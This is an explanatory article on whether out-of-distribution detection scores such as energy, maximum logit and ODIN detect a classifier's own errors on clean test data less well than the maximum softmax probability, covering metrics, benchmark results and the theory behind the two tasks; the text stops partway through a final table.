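# Do Out-of-Distribution Detection Scores Help or Harm Misclassification Detection on Clean Test Data?

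## What are the two detection tasks and how are scores for them judged?

An image classifier assigns every image it receives to one of a fixed list of classes, and some of its answers are wrong. Two related fields of research try to catch the wrong answers by scoring every answer and rejecting those with low scores. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, looks for images that belong to a listed class but were given the wrong label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for images that belong to no listed class, so any label would be wrong. Both tasks depend on how well the score ranks answers, but experiments since 2022 have often found that many scores built for OOD detection separate correct answers from misclassifications less well than the classifier's own probability does.

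Zhu, Cheng and colleagues illustrate the failures with a self-driving car in *RCL*, a paper on training one model for both tasks. The car may read a "turn left" sign as "turn right", although it learned both signs. It may also label a sheep, which it never learned, as "road". The sign is in-distribution (ID) data, which has the same classes and the same kind of pictures as the training set. The sheep is OOD. A known sign photographed through snow is an example of covariate shift, where the picture looks different but its class is the same. "Clean" test data are ID data without covariate shift.

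### From picture to score

A neural-network classifier works in stages. Its layers turn the picture into a vector of numbers, the features. From the features the last layer computes one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier predicts the first class. The top figure, 0.84, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual baseline for both tasks. Because the exponential grows so quickly, modest changes in the logits move the MSP a good deal. If the first logit rises from 4 to 6, the MSP goes to 0.98.

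In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same decision rule for both tasks, accepting a picture if its score reaches a threshold and rejecting it otherwise. In OOD detection, the test set mixes known and unknown classes, and every known-class picture should score higher than every unknown-class one. In misclassification detection, all the pictures come from known classes, and those the model classifies correctly should score higher than those it gets wrong.

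So a misread "turn left" sign ought to score high in the first task and low in the second. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to this on practical grounds. The usual OOD test rewards a score for accepting some of the classifier's wrong answers, even when the purpose is to stop them. They argue for judging every score by how well it finds the classifier's failures, whatever the cause. Unified failure detection therefore accepts correct ID predictions and rejects both ID errors and OOD inputs.

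### Two reasons to refuse an answer

The distinction is much older than deep learning. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied classifiers that may decline to answer, an idea he first put forward in 1957. His rule rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely class falls below $1 - t$, where $t$ is the loss from a rejection as a fraction of the loss from an error. If an error has a loss of 1, accepting a prediction that is right with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $1 - p$, and rejecting it has a loss of $t$, so rejecting is better exactly when $p < 1 - t$. For example, if a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, every prediction with less than a 0.9 probability of being right should go to a human. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains that no other rule reaches the same error rate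 with fewer rejections.

The optimality depends on knowing the true probabilities and all the classes. The second assumption is the problem here, because class probabilities add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for an input that belongs to none of them. Dalitz gives the example of a recognition program that has to match fragments of a broken symbol in a Greek chant book from 1847 to whole symbols. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson named Chow's case "ambiguity reject" and added a second kind, "distance reject", for a pattern that lies too far from the training examples to belong to any class. They measured the mean distance from the new pattern to its $k$ nearest training examples. Today's KNN score is closely related, but uses only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour.

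Later papers make the same distinction under slightly different names. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides rejection into ambiguity and novelty, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) keeps that division. The older literature did not require a single score for both. Dalitz remarked that the two kinds of rejection could use different confidence measures, and he regarded it as mostly luck when a probability estimate also detected a pattern from an unknown class.

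Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for both tasks. Much of their evidence came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes, which still dominate this research. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen error 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87% of the time on CIFAR-100. When in-distribution images were compared with photographs of scenes from another dataset, the in-distribution image had the higher MSP 95% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100. The MSP was useful for ranking examples but poor as a probability, since wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average MSP of 80%. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*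 (2021), the paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Most later work took up only that task and left out misclassification detection.

### Post-hoc scores and training methods

Later researchers tried to beat the MSP with post-hoc scores and new training methods. Post-hoc methods compute a different score from the trained network without changing it. For example, energy and maximum logit use the logits, and the KNN score uses the features. Training methods change how the network learns. LogitNorm fixes the length of the logit vector during training, and outlier exposure (OE) trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on auxiliary images from other classes.

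Post-hoc scores are practical because they need no retraining. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) points out that the supply of possible OOD pictures is endless, so retraining on them takes a lot of computation and is never complete. For misclassification detection, it also matters that a post-hoc score cannot change which pictures the classifier gets wrong, while a training method almost certainly will. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports the same classification accuracy, 73.30%, for the MSP, energy and maximum logit with ResNet110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-100, because all three scores come from the same trained networks. Accuracy is 71.68% for the networks trained with LogitNorm and 75.77% for those trained with OpenMix, the paper's own method.

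### Three metrics on six predictions

Suppose a classifier labels six clean pictures. It gets four right, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong, with scores of 0.70 and 0.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With correct predictions as the positives, there are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in every pair except 0.60 against 0.70, so AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. Guessing gives 50%. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies the same measure to text, testing whether models that check for false statements are more confident when they are right.

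AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which shows how risk changes as a user accepts more predictions, starting from the highest score. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them.

| Predictions accepted | Lowest score accepted | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 | 1/4 |
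| 5 | 0.60 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 1/3 |

The average of the six risks is about 0.131, and lower is better. Researchers usually report this multiplied by 1,000, as 131. Jaeger and colleagues compute the area with trapezoids instead of a plain average. That gives 0.103 here, but on a test set of 10,000 pictures the two methods give nearly the same result.

FPR95 is the share of negative cases that pass the threshold when it is set to pass 95% of the positive cases. Again, lower is better. With only four correct predictions, passing 95% means passing all four, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60. One of the two errors, the one at 0.70, also passes, so FPR95 is 50%.

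### What each metric hides

AUROC does not measure how many errors there are. Two small changes to the example show this. In the first, the classifier makes twice as many correct predictions, two at each of the four scores. In the second, it keeps the original six predictions and makes two more mistakes, on pictures scored 0.30 and 0.20.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
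| Original six predictions | 67% | 87.5% | 0.131 |
| Correct predictions doubled | 80% | 87.5% | 0.058 |
| Two easily spotted errors added | 50% | 93.8% | 0.214 |

The doubled classifier ranks its errors exactly as well as the original does, but its AURC is less than half as large. The last classifier has the best AUROC because its new mistakes are easy to detect, even though it is the worst of the three to rely on.

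*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that researchers should not compare misclassification AUROC between models, because each model makes different errors and so is scored on a different detection problem. OOD detection mostly avoids this, since whether an image shows an unknown class does not depend on the model. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) takes a milder view. Across 484 models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy, so AUROC does not favour poor classifiers in general. This is some reassurance for large surveys of models, but it is weak evidence about any particular pair, and papers on training methods compare particular pairs.

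Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric because it counts both the errors a method causes and those it fails to catch. Their best example is ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. On both CIFAR datasets, it had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC (times 1,000, lower is better), with 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 and 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10. The AURC ranking seems to be the right one for someone choosing a system to deploy.

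AURC can mislead as a measure of how well a method ranks errors, because it also improves when accuracy rises. In the OpenMix experiments with ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, RegMixup, a training method that blends pairs of training pictures, lowered AURC from 89.05 to 75.76, which looks like a large gain in misclassification detection. But AUROC hardly changed, from 84.91% to 84.80%. The AURC gain came from accuracy, which rose from 73.30% to 76.15%.

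Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, offer a partial correction, which subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking would reach with the same number of errors. For the original six predictions the perfect figure is 0.089, which leaves an excess of 0.042. Jaeger and colleagues object that this removes the information about accuracy that made AURC worth having. Some of that information remains, since the doubled classifier has an excess of only 0.027 with the same AUROC as before.

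Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, describe AURC as the foremost metric for classifiers that may abstain. But AURC also penalizes confident errors very heavily, which can matter even when accuracy is fixed. Moving the fourth-place error in the example up one place at a time lowers AUROC by 12.5 points at each step, but raises AURC by 0.056, then 0.083, then 0.167. The increases grow because an error counts at every level from its place onward and weighs most when few predictions have been accepted. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) constructs a case in which AURC improves while AUROC and accuracy both get worse. It proposes a variant, AUGRC, that divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of by the accepted ones. Most of the published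 comparisons of OOD scores predate AUGRC and report plain AURC.

Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change AUROC, because the same pairs stay in the same order. The FPR95 threshold, however, depends on the least confident correct predictions if those are the positives, and on the most confident errors if the errors are. In the six-picture example, FPR95 was 50% with correct predictions as the positives. With errors as the positives, the threshold must catch both errors, so it flags everything scoring 0.70 or less. That includes one of the four correct predictions, which makes FPR95 25%.

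Of the two papers that supply much of the evidence on training methods, the OpenMix paper takes correct predictions as the positives, and the RCL paper takes failures. For the MSP with ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, they report almost the same AUROC (84.91% and 84.80%) but very different FPR95 (65.65% and 52.07%). The gap of more than 13 points comes from the choice of positives, not from a better baseline in the RCL paper, so FPR95 figures can only be compared within each paper.

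### What counts as help or harm

The fair way to judge a post-hoc score is to compare it with the MSP on the same trained network. The predictions and accuracy are then identical, so any difference comes from the ranking. A score helps if it raises AUROC and lowers AURC relative to the MSP, and harms if it does the reverse. When the two metrics disagree, the reason is probably a few very confident errors.

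The baseline for a training method is a normally trained network with the same architecture and the same labelled training images, and accuracy has to be reported alongside the other metrics. If accuracy is unchanged, a method that lowers AUROC and raises AURC has harmed misclassification detection. If accuracy rises and AURC improves but AUROC stays the same, as with RegMixup, the classifier has improved but the detection of its remaining errors has not. A fall in both AUROC and accuracy is harder to interpret because the two networks make different mistakes, but a higher AURC would still mean more undetected errors for the user.

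Small gaps are weak evidence in either case. Over three training runs of ResNet110 in the OpenMix experiments, the MSP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.13 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.46 points on CIFAR-10, so a difference of a few tenths on CIFAR-10 may be chance.

Numerical precision can also affect the baseline, the MSP. Jaeger and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. On CIFAR-10, the MSP's AUROC for a vision transformer, a newer and more accurate kind of network, was 85.85% in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.90% in 64-bit. For the older convolutional network, it was 93.73% at both precisions. A score that uses the logits directly avoids this rounding, so it could appear to beat the MSP by several points for that reason alone.

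## What happens when logit-based OOD scores are used to catch errors on clean test data?

Energy, maximum logit and ODIN are well-known post-hoc OOD scores based on a classifier's logits. In nearly every comparison on the same trained network and clean data, they detect errors less well than the MSP. The drop in AUROC ranges from 0 to 18 points, depending on the score, the network and the dataset.

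### What each score computes

Maximum logit is the simplest of the three. It takes the largest logit, $z_{\max}$, and skips the softmax. Energy combines the logits of all the classes:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. Low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input, so the confidence score is $-E$, called the energy score below. With $T = 1$, a short identity links it to the other two scores:

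$$\log(\text{MSP}) = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} = \text{maximum logit} - \text{energy score}$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two logit scores have in common. Adding 10 to every logit raises both scores by 10 but does not change the MSP, which depends only on the differences between logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), a study of OOD detection on apple leaf images, says the advantage of energy is that it keeps the absolute size of the logits, which softmax normalises away.

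The identity also shows that the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by only $-\log(\text{MSP})$, which is 0.01 when the MSP is 0.99 and 0.69 when the MSP is 0.5. Energy therefore raises the scores of uncertain predictions slightly more than those of confident ones. Catching errors calls for lower scores on uncertain predictions, so energy should do slightly worse than maximum logit at this task.

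ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017, keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. It divides the logits by a temperature well above 1. It also shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class, then runs the network again on the altered picture $\tilde{x}$:

$$\text{ODIN}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(\tilde{x})/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\tilde{x})/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\big)$$

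where $p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)$ is the predicted class's probability at temperature $T$. The idea is that the shift raises the score of familiar pictures more than that of unfamiliar ones.

The temperature has a side effect on errors. When $T$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and the top probability among $K$ classes is roughly

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

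where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. ODIN then ranks pictures by how far the top logit stands above the average, and a strong runner-up matters no more than any other class.

Two hypothetical images show how the scores can conflict. A three-class classifier gives image A logits of 4, 2 and 1, and image B logits of 8, 7 and 1.

| Score | Picture A | Picture B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.84 | 0.73 | A |
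| Maximum logit | 4 | 8 | B |
| Energy score, $T = 1$ | 4.17 | 8.31 | B |
| ODIN, $T = 10$, no pixel shift | 0.391 | 0.416 | B |

Picture B has large logits, but its top two are nearly equal. If the classifier got A right and B wrong, only the MSP ranks them correctly. How often this happens with real pictures has to be measured.

### Clean errors on CIFAR

Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison in the OpenMix paper. They trained three convolutional architectures (ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, and ranked the test predictions with every score. The test contains only clean ID pictures. These are the average AUROCs, in percent:

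| Dataset and network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 85.00 | 84.72 | 79.45 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 90.60 | 90.47 | 74.70 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 89.57 | 89.21 | 82.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 77.73 | 76.80 | 68.95 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 85.62 | 85.05 | 81.02 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 79.14 | 78.03 | 75.71 |

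The MSP performs best in every row. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, AUROC falls from about 85% under the MSP to 69% under ODIN, although both scores rank the same predictions. AURC (times 1,000) also worsens, from 89 for the MSP to 125 for maximum logit, 129 for energy and 168 for ODIN. The drop in AUROC is unlikely to be due to chance, since the largest standard deviation among these four scores' AUROCs is 1.95 points, for ODIN. Energy is also 0.1 to 1.1 points below maximum logit in all six rows, as the identity suggests.

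The loss depends a good deal on the architecture. With maximum logit, ResNet110 loses 5.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on CIFAR-100, while WideResNet loses only 2.5 and 2.9. A more accurate classifier does not always lose less. WideResNet is the most accurate of the three, but ODIN's worst loss, 18.4 points, is with WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The effect of the dataset also varies by architecture. Going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 nearly doubles DenseNet's loss from maximum logit, from 3.6 to 7.1 points, but hardly changes WideResNet's.

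All three scores did beat the MSP at OOD detection with every architecture, by 0.8 to 4.1 points of AUROC averaged over six OOD datasets. But in each of the six settings, the loss in detecting clean errors was larger than the gain in detecting OOD images. The trade-off looks less lopsided when measured by FPR95. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, switching from the MSP to energy cut the share of OOD images that were accepted from 51.69% to 33.98%, and raised the share of errors that were accepted from 43.33% to 53.89%.

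*Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, by Zhu and colleagues, reports the same CIFAR figures for the MSP, maximum logit, energy and ODIN as the OpenMix paper, so it does not independently confirm those results. It also tests ReAct, a post-hoc method that caps unusually large activations inside the network. ReAct's AUROC was 1.0 point below the MSP's with WideResNet on CIFAR-10, but 18.2 points below it with DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

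Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to accuracies of 70.20% and 76.14%, and again found that popular OOD methods were worse than the MSP at separating errors from correct predictions on clean test data.

### Animal photographs, tissue slides and transformers

Jaeger and colleagues provide the best independent check, though only for maximum logit. They used six datasets, three of which have larger and more realistic images than CIFAR: iWildCam (photographs of animals from automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories) and CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour). The others were SVHN, which has small pictures of house numbers, and the CIFAR datasets. They tested convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained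 on ImageNet, generally over five training runs. The AUROCs below are for clean ID test data, in percent.

| Dataset | Convolutional: MSP | Convolutional: maximum logit | Transformer: MSP | Transformer: maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 89.1 | 82.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| BREEDS | 93.8 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 89.4 |
| CAMELYON | 89.2 | 89.2 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 84.8 | 90.3 | 84.5 |
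| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 92.8 |
| SVHN | 92.9 | 91.5 | 90.2 | 87.8 |

Maximum logit does worse everywhere except on CAMELYON with the convolutional network, where the two scores tie. The largest gap, 6.8 points, is on the animal photographs, so the harm is not limited to tiny images. Maximum logit also does worse with the transformer, by at least 2 points on five of the six datasets.

The table's comparison for the convolutional network on CIFAR-100 is unfair because Jaeger and colleagues chose between training with and without dropout separately for each score. The MSP results therefore come from networks with 75.1% accuracy, and the maximum logit results from networks with 73.3%. The AURCs (times 1,000) are 70.2 for the MSP and 87.6 for maximum logit, a gap that exaggerates the harm. Their separate test of numerical precision includes an MSP result at 73.3% accuracy, with an AURC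 of 77.4 and an AUROC of 87.3%. Using that result as the baseline shrinks the AURC gap by about 40%, but the AUROC gap stays at roughly 2.5 points.

The losses seem to grow with the number of classes. With the transformer, the loss is 0.8 points on CAMELYON (two classes), 2.1 and 2.4 points on the ten-class datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), 4.9 points on BREEDS (13 classes), and more than 5 points on both CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and iWildCam (182 classes). This is only suggestive, because the datasets differ in many other ways, including how accurate the classifiers are.

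The loss also varies between networks on the same data. On CIFAR-10, maximum logit lowered AUROC by 1.1 points for Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional network, a VGG-13, and by 5.1 points for ResNet110 in the OpenMix experiments. Any single figure for the harm is therefore specific to a particular network and training recipe.

Scores that use only the unaltered softmax probabilities do not show this harm. Jaeger and colleagues also tested predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. On clean data, its AUROC was within 0.2 points of the MSP's on every dataset and both kinds of network. DOCTOR, a score built from the sum of the squared probabilities, came within 0.1 points of the MSP in all six settings of the OpenMix paper. Changing the formula is therefore harmless in itself, and the harm appears when the score brings back the size of the logits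 or, as in ODIN, flattens the probabilities and alters the input image.

In a separate test with pictures from new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the classifier's ID errors and measured how well each score separated correct ID predictions from OOD pictures. The ranking of the scores often reversed in this test. For the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, maximum logit raised AUROC from 95.8% to 97.6% when the OOD pictures came from SVHN, even though it is worse at finding the network's own mistakes.

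### What happens when OOD pictures join the test

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, measured clean errors alone and then mixed in OOD images. They built two benchmarks. CIFAR-40 uses 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes for training and the other 60 as similar but unknown classes. ImageNet-200 is built in much the same way from full-size photographs. Both also include OOD images quite unlike the training data, such as textures, food or random noise. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-40 and a ResNet152 on ImageNet-200, five times each.

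Their main metric is AURC (times 1,000, lower is better). In the mixed test, every OOD picture counts as an error.

| Test | MSP | ODIN | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-40, clean errors only | 75.25 | 89.14 | 90.08 |
| CIFAR-40, with OOD pictures | 773.15 | 802.19 | 801.93 |
| ImageNet-200, clean errors only | 42.12 | 45.33 | 67.29 |
| ImageNet-200, with OOD pictures | 585.74 | 590.13 | 618.16 |

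The mixed figures are very large because the CIFAR-40 test has about seven OOD images for every ID image, and the ImageNet-200 test has more than three. The MSP still performs better, even though such a mixture should favour OOD scores. One reason is that ODIN did little to improve OOD detection here. On CIFAR-40, it left AUROC almost unchanged for house numbers and textures, and its only large gain was on random noise.

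Kim and colleagues chose ODIN's settings for ImageNet-200 using a separate set of OOD images. The search picked a temperature of 10 and no pixel shift, so ODIN was just MSP at a higher temperature. AURC rose from 42.12 with MSP to 45.33 with ODIN. This rise is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which is about 4.8, although both scores used the same five networks and so share some of that variation. OOD detection showed no clear benefit either, with AUROC changing by between −2.2 and +0.5 points across the four OOD datasets.

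In this benchmark, Kim and colleagues report a very poor result for a method labelled "energy", with a clean-error AURC of 161.88 on CIFAR-40. But they had first fine-tuned the network on outlier images, and its accuracy fell from 74.43% to 68.92%. The result is therefore not reliable evidence about the post-hoc energy score.

Shah's 2026 study applied energy post-hoc to a ResNet-18 that recognises apple-leaf diseases. Using energy instead of the MSP changed OOD AUROC from 48.2% to 51.6% on cars, from 77.5% to 77.7% on textures and from 41.5% to 40.4% on flowers. Shah did not test whether energy detected the network's own mistakes. Still, the results show that energy can fail to improve OOD detection on specialised images, and that improvement is the usual justification for accepting some harm to misclassification detection.

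### Medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores, including the softmax baseline, on six medical datasets, with images ranging from 28×28-pixel cell images to 512×512-pixel retinal photographs. All the errors were on ID data. They repeated most of the training five times and compared the scores by AUROC and by the share of errors accepted when the system accepted 80% of correct predictions.

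None of the other eight scores consistently beat the softmax baseline. They included ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a distance-based network called DUQ, several of which had earlier done well at OOD detection. The authors conclude that better OOD detection does not necessarily mean better error detection.

This study is too narrow to count as evidence against OOD scores in general, though people sometimes cite it that way. Bernhardt and colleagues did not test energy, maximum logit or ODIN. They also did not measure OOD detection, and relied on earlier papers for the claim that the alternatives were good at it. The alternatives failed to beat the baseline consistently, which is a milder result than the steady losses on CIFAR. The study does add evidence that the softmax baseline is hard to beat outside everyday photographs.

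### Where a logit-based score keeps up

The tie on CAMELYON probably arises because the dataset has only two classes. With two classes, the MSP depends only on the gap between the logits. If training leaves the logits roughly equal and opposite, say 3 and −3, the maximum logit is about half the gap and gives nearly the same ranking as the MSP. This relationship doesn't hold in general with more classes.

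Logit scores sometimes appear to beat the MSP because of the 32-bit rounding that Jaeger and colleagues found in the MSP. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, maximum logit's AUROC is 7 points higher than the 32-bit MSP's but 2 points lower than the 64-bit MSP's. On BREEDS, the AUROC is 88.88% for the 32-bit MSP, 89.4% for maximum logit and 94.35% for the 64-bit MSP. I would distrust any report of a logit score beating the MSP on a very confident network unless it states the floating-point precision.

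A moderate temperature alone has little effect on error detection. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one number, usually fitted on held-out data so that the probabilities match the actual accuracy. With two classes, this leaves the ranking of images by confidence unchanged, so it cannot affect error detection. Bernhardt and colleagues make this argument in general, but with more than two classes the temperature changes how much the weaker classes count in the softmax sum, so two images can swap places.

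Changing the temperature could do little to improve on the MSP in the networks Zhu and colleagues tested on CIFAR. When they fitted the temperature on held-out data, AUROC fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Even fitting it on the test set, which no real user could do, raised AUROC by at most 0.24 points.

A more promising approach is to remove the effect of the logits' overall size. The logit margin, which is the top logit minus the second, partly does this. It is 2 for picture A above and 1 for picture B, so it ranks them in the same order as the MSP. Adding a constant to all the logits changes neither score, but doubling every logit doubles the margin.

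*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, a 2023 paper on classifiers that may abstain, goes further. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes subtracting the average logit and dividing by the length of the resulting vector, without retraining:

$$z' = \frac{z - \bar{z}}{\tau \, \lVert z - \bar{z} \rVert_p}$$

The user tunes the exponent $p$, which sets how length is measured. The temperature $\tau$ does not affect the ranking if the final score is the maximum logit or the margin, because it rescales every score by the same factor. With $p = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, the maximum normalised logit is 0.77 for picture A and 0.50 for picture B, which restores the MSP's order. Doubling all of a picture's logits would leave its score unchanged.

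This method is easy to confuse with LogitNorm, which applies a similar idea during training. Success with the normalised score would not show that raw maximum logit is safe, because normalisation removes the information that maximum logit was meant to preserve.

### How general is the harm?

There is strong evidence that maximum logit detects errors less well than the MSP. Its AUROC is lower in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network in the OpenMix experiments and the study by Jaeger and colleagues, and equal in the other. The two studies came from separate groups that used different training recipes, and some of the largest drops in AUROC are on full-size photographs.

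The evidence for energy is narrower. All the detailed clean-error figures above come from one research group and use 32×32-pixel images, and the ImageNet comparison is from the same group. But energy is so close to maximum logit, especially for confident predictions, that I would be surprised if it didn't also cause the harm that Jaeger and colleagues measured for maximum logit on larger images. I expect the losses to be similar or slightly worse.

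ODIN is the hardest score to judge. Two groups found that it weakened error detection on small images, but the drop on ImageNet-200 was within the noise. Its temperature and input perturbation size can vary widely, and researchers normally tune them for OOD detection, so a result at one setting may not hold at another.

Only one study covers transformers, and it tests a single transformer architecture. None of these comparisons includes a vision-language model such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. CLIP's logits are scaled similarities with a fixed upper limit, so their size may carry different information, and the drops in error detection measured on ordinary classifiers may not occur with CLIP.

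## Why can a score that recognises unfamiliar inputs rank right and wrong answers badly?

Energy and maximum logit detect errors on clean test data less well than the MSP in nearly every comparison. A plausible theoretical reason is that the ideal score for misclassification detection depends on how certain the label is, while the ideal score for OOD detection depends on how common the input is among ID data compared with OOD data. These can differ, because a common input can have an uncertain label and a rare one can have an obvious label.

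### The two optimal rules

In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues give the expected loss for each task and the rule that minimises it. Each rule follows from comparing the loss from accepting an input $x$ with the loss from rejecting it.

For misclassification detection, the result is Chow's rule. If a rejection costs $c$ times as much as an error, the system should accept when

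$$\max_y P(y|x) \ge 1 - c$$

The density of $x$ does not appear in this rule, so a very rare input is acceptable if its label is clear.

In OOD detection, a share $\pi$ of the test inputs is ID and the rest is OOD. Rejecting an ID input costs 1, and so does accepting an OOD one. At a given $x$, rejection contributes $\pi \, p(x|\text{in})$ to the expected cost and acceptance contributes $(1-\pi) \, p(x|\text{out})$. The system should accept when

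$$\frac{p(x|\text{in})}{p(x|\text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The OOD detection task is defined without the class label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) likewise describes the benchmark task as binary classification of inputs, whether the OOD inputs come from a new class, a corruption or a different domain. Changing $\pi$ or the costs moves the threshold but does not change the ranking by density ratio.

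These rules rest on some strong assumptions. Both need the true probabilities, which nobody knows for photographs. Chow's rule also needs a classifier that picks the most likely class. If a network labels an obvious cat as a dog, $\max_y P(y|x)$ may be 0.99, and the rule would accept the mistake. For a real network $h$, the right quantity is the probability that its own answer is correct:

$$\eta_h(x) = P(h(x) = Y \mid X = x)$$

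Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call this the correctness posterior in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Ranking by it is equivalent to ranking by the density of correct predictions divided by the density of wrong ones. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) builds on this kind of likelihood ratio.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that ID and OOD inputs occupy different parts of the input space. Taken literally, this makes $p(x|\text{out})$ zero for every ID input, so the density ratio is infinite for all of them. A perfect OOD score would then leave right and wrong answers tied, with an AUROC of 50%, rather than put them in the wrong order. The score can rank ID inputs only if the two distributions overlap or the ratio is estimated imperfectly.

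### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose each input is a single number and there are two equally common classes. One follows N(−1, 1), a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the other follows N(1, 1). The best classifier assigns negative numbers to the first class and positive numbers to the second, and it is right 84% of the time. Suppose OOD inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, so $p(x|\text{out})$ is 0.05 in that range. Because this density is constant, the density ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the ID density.

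| Input | ID density | Density ratio | Probability of the likelier class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.242 | 4.8 | 50% |
| $x = 1.5$ | 0.185 | 3.7 | 95.3% |
| $x = 3$ | 0.027 | 0.5 | 99.75% |

The data are densest at $x = 0$, where both labels are equally likely. At $x = 3$ the label is almost certain, but the density is about nine times lower. A density score therefore assigns higher confidence to the prediction at $x = 0$, which is more likely to be wrong. Density falls and certainty rises with distance from zero, so the score ranks all points on the line in reverse order of certainty.

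The result changes when the means move to −3 and 3. The density is now 0.004 at the boundary, $x = 0$, and 0.199 at $x = 3$, so low density becomes a useful sign of error. The sign is still imperfect, because at $x = 6$ the density is 0.002, half of that at the boundary, although the label is practically certain.

The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones shows how much depends on the distance between the classes:

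| Class means | Accuracy | AUROC, true class probability | AUROC, density |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 84.1% | 80% | 20% |
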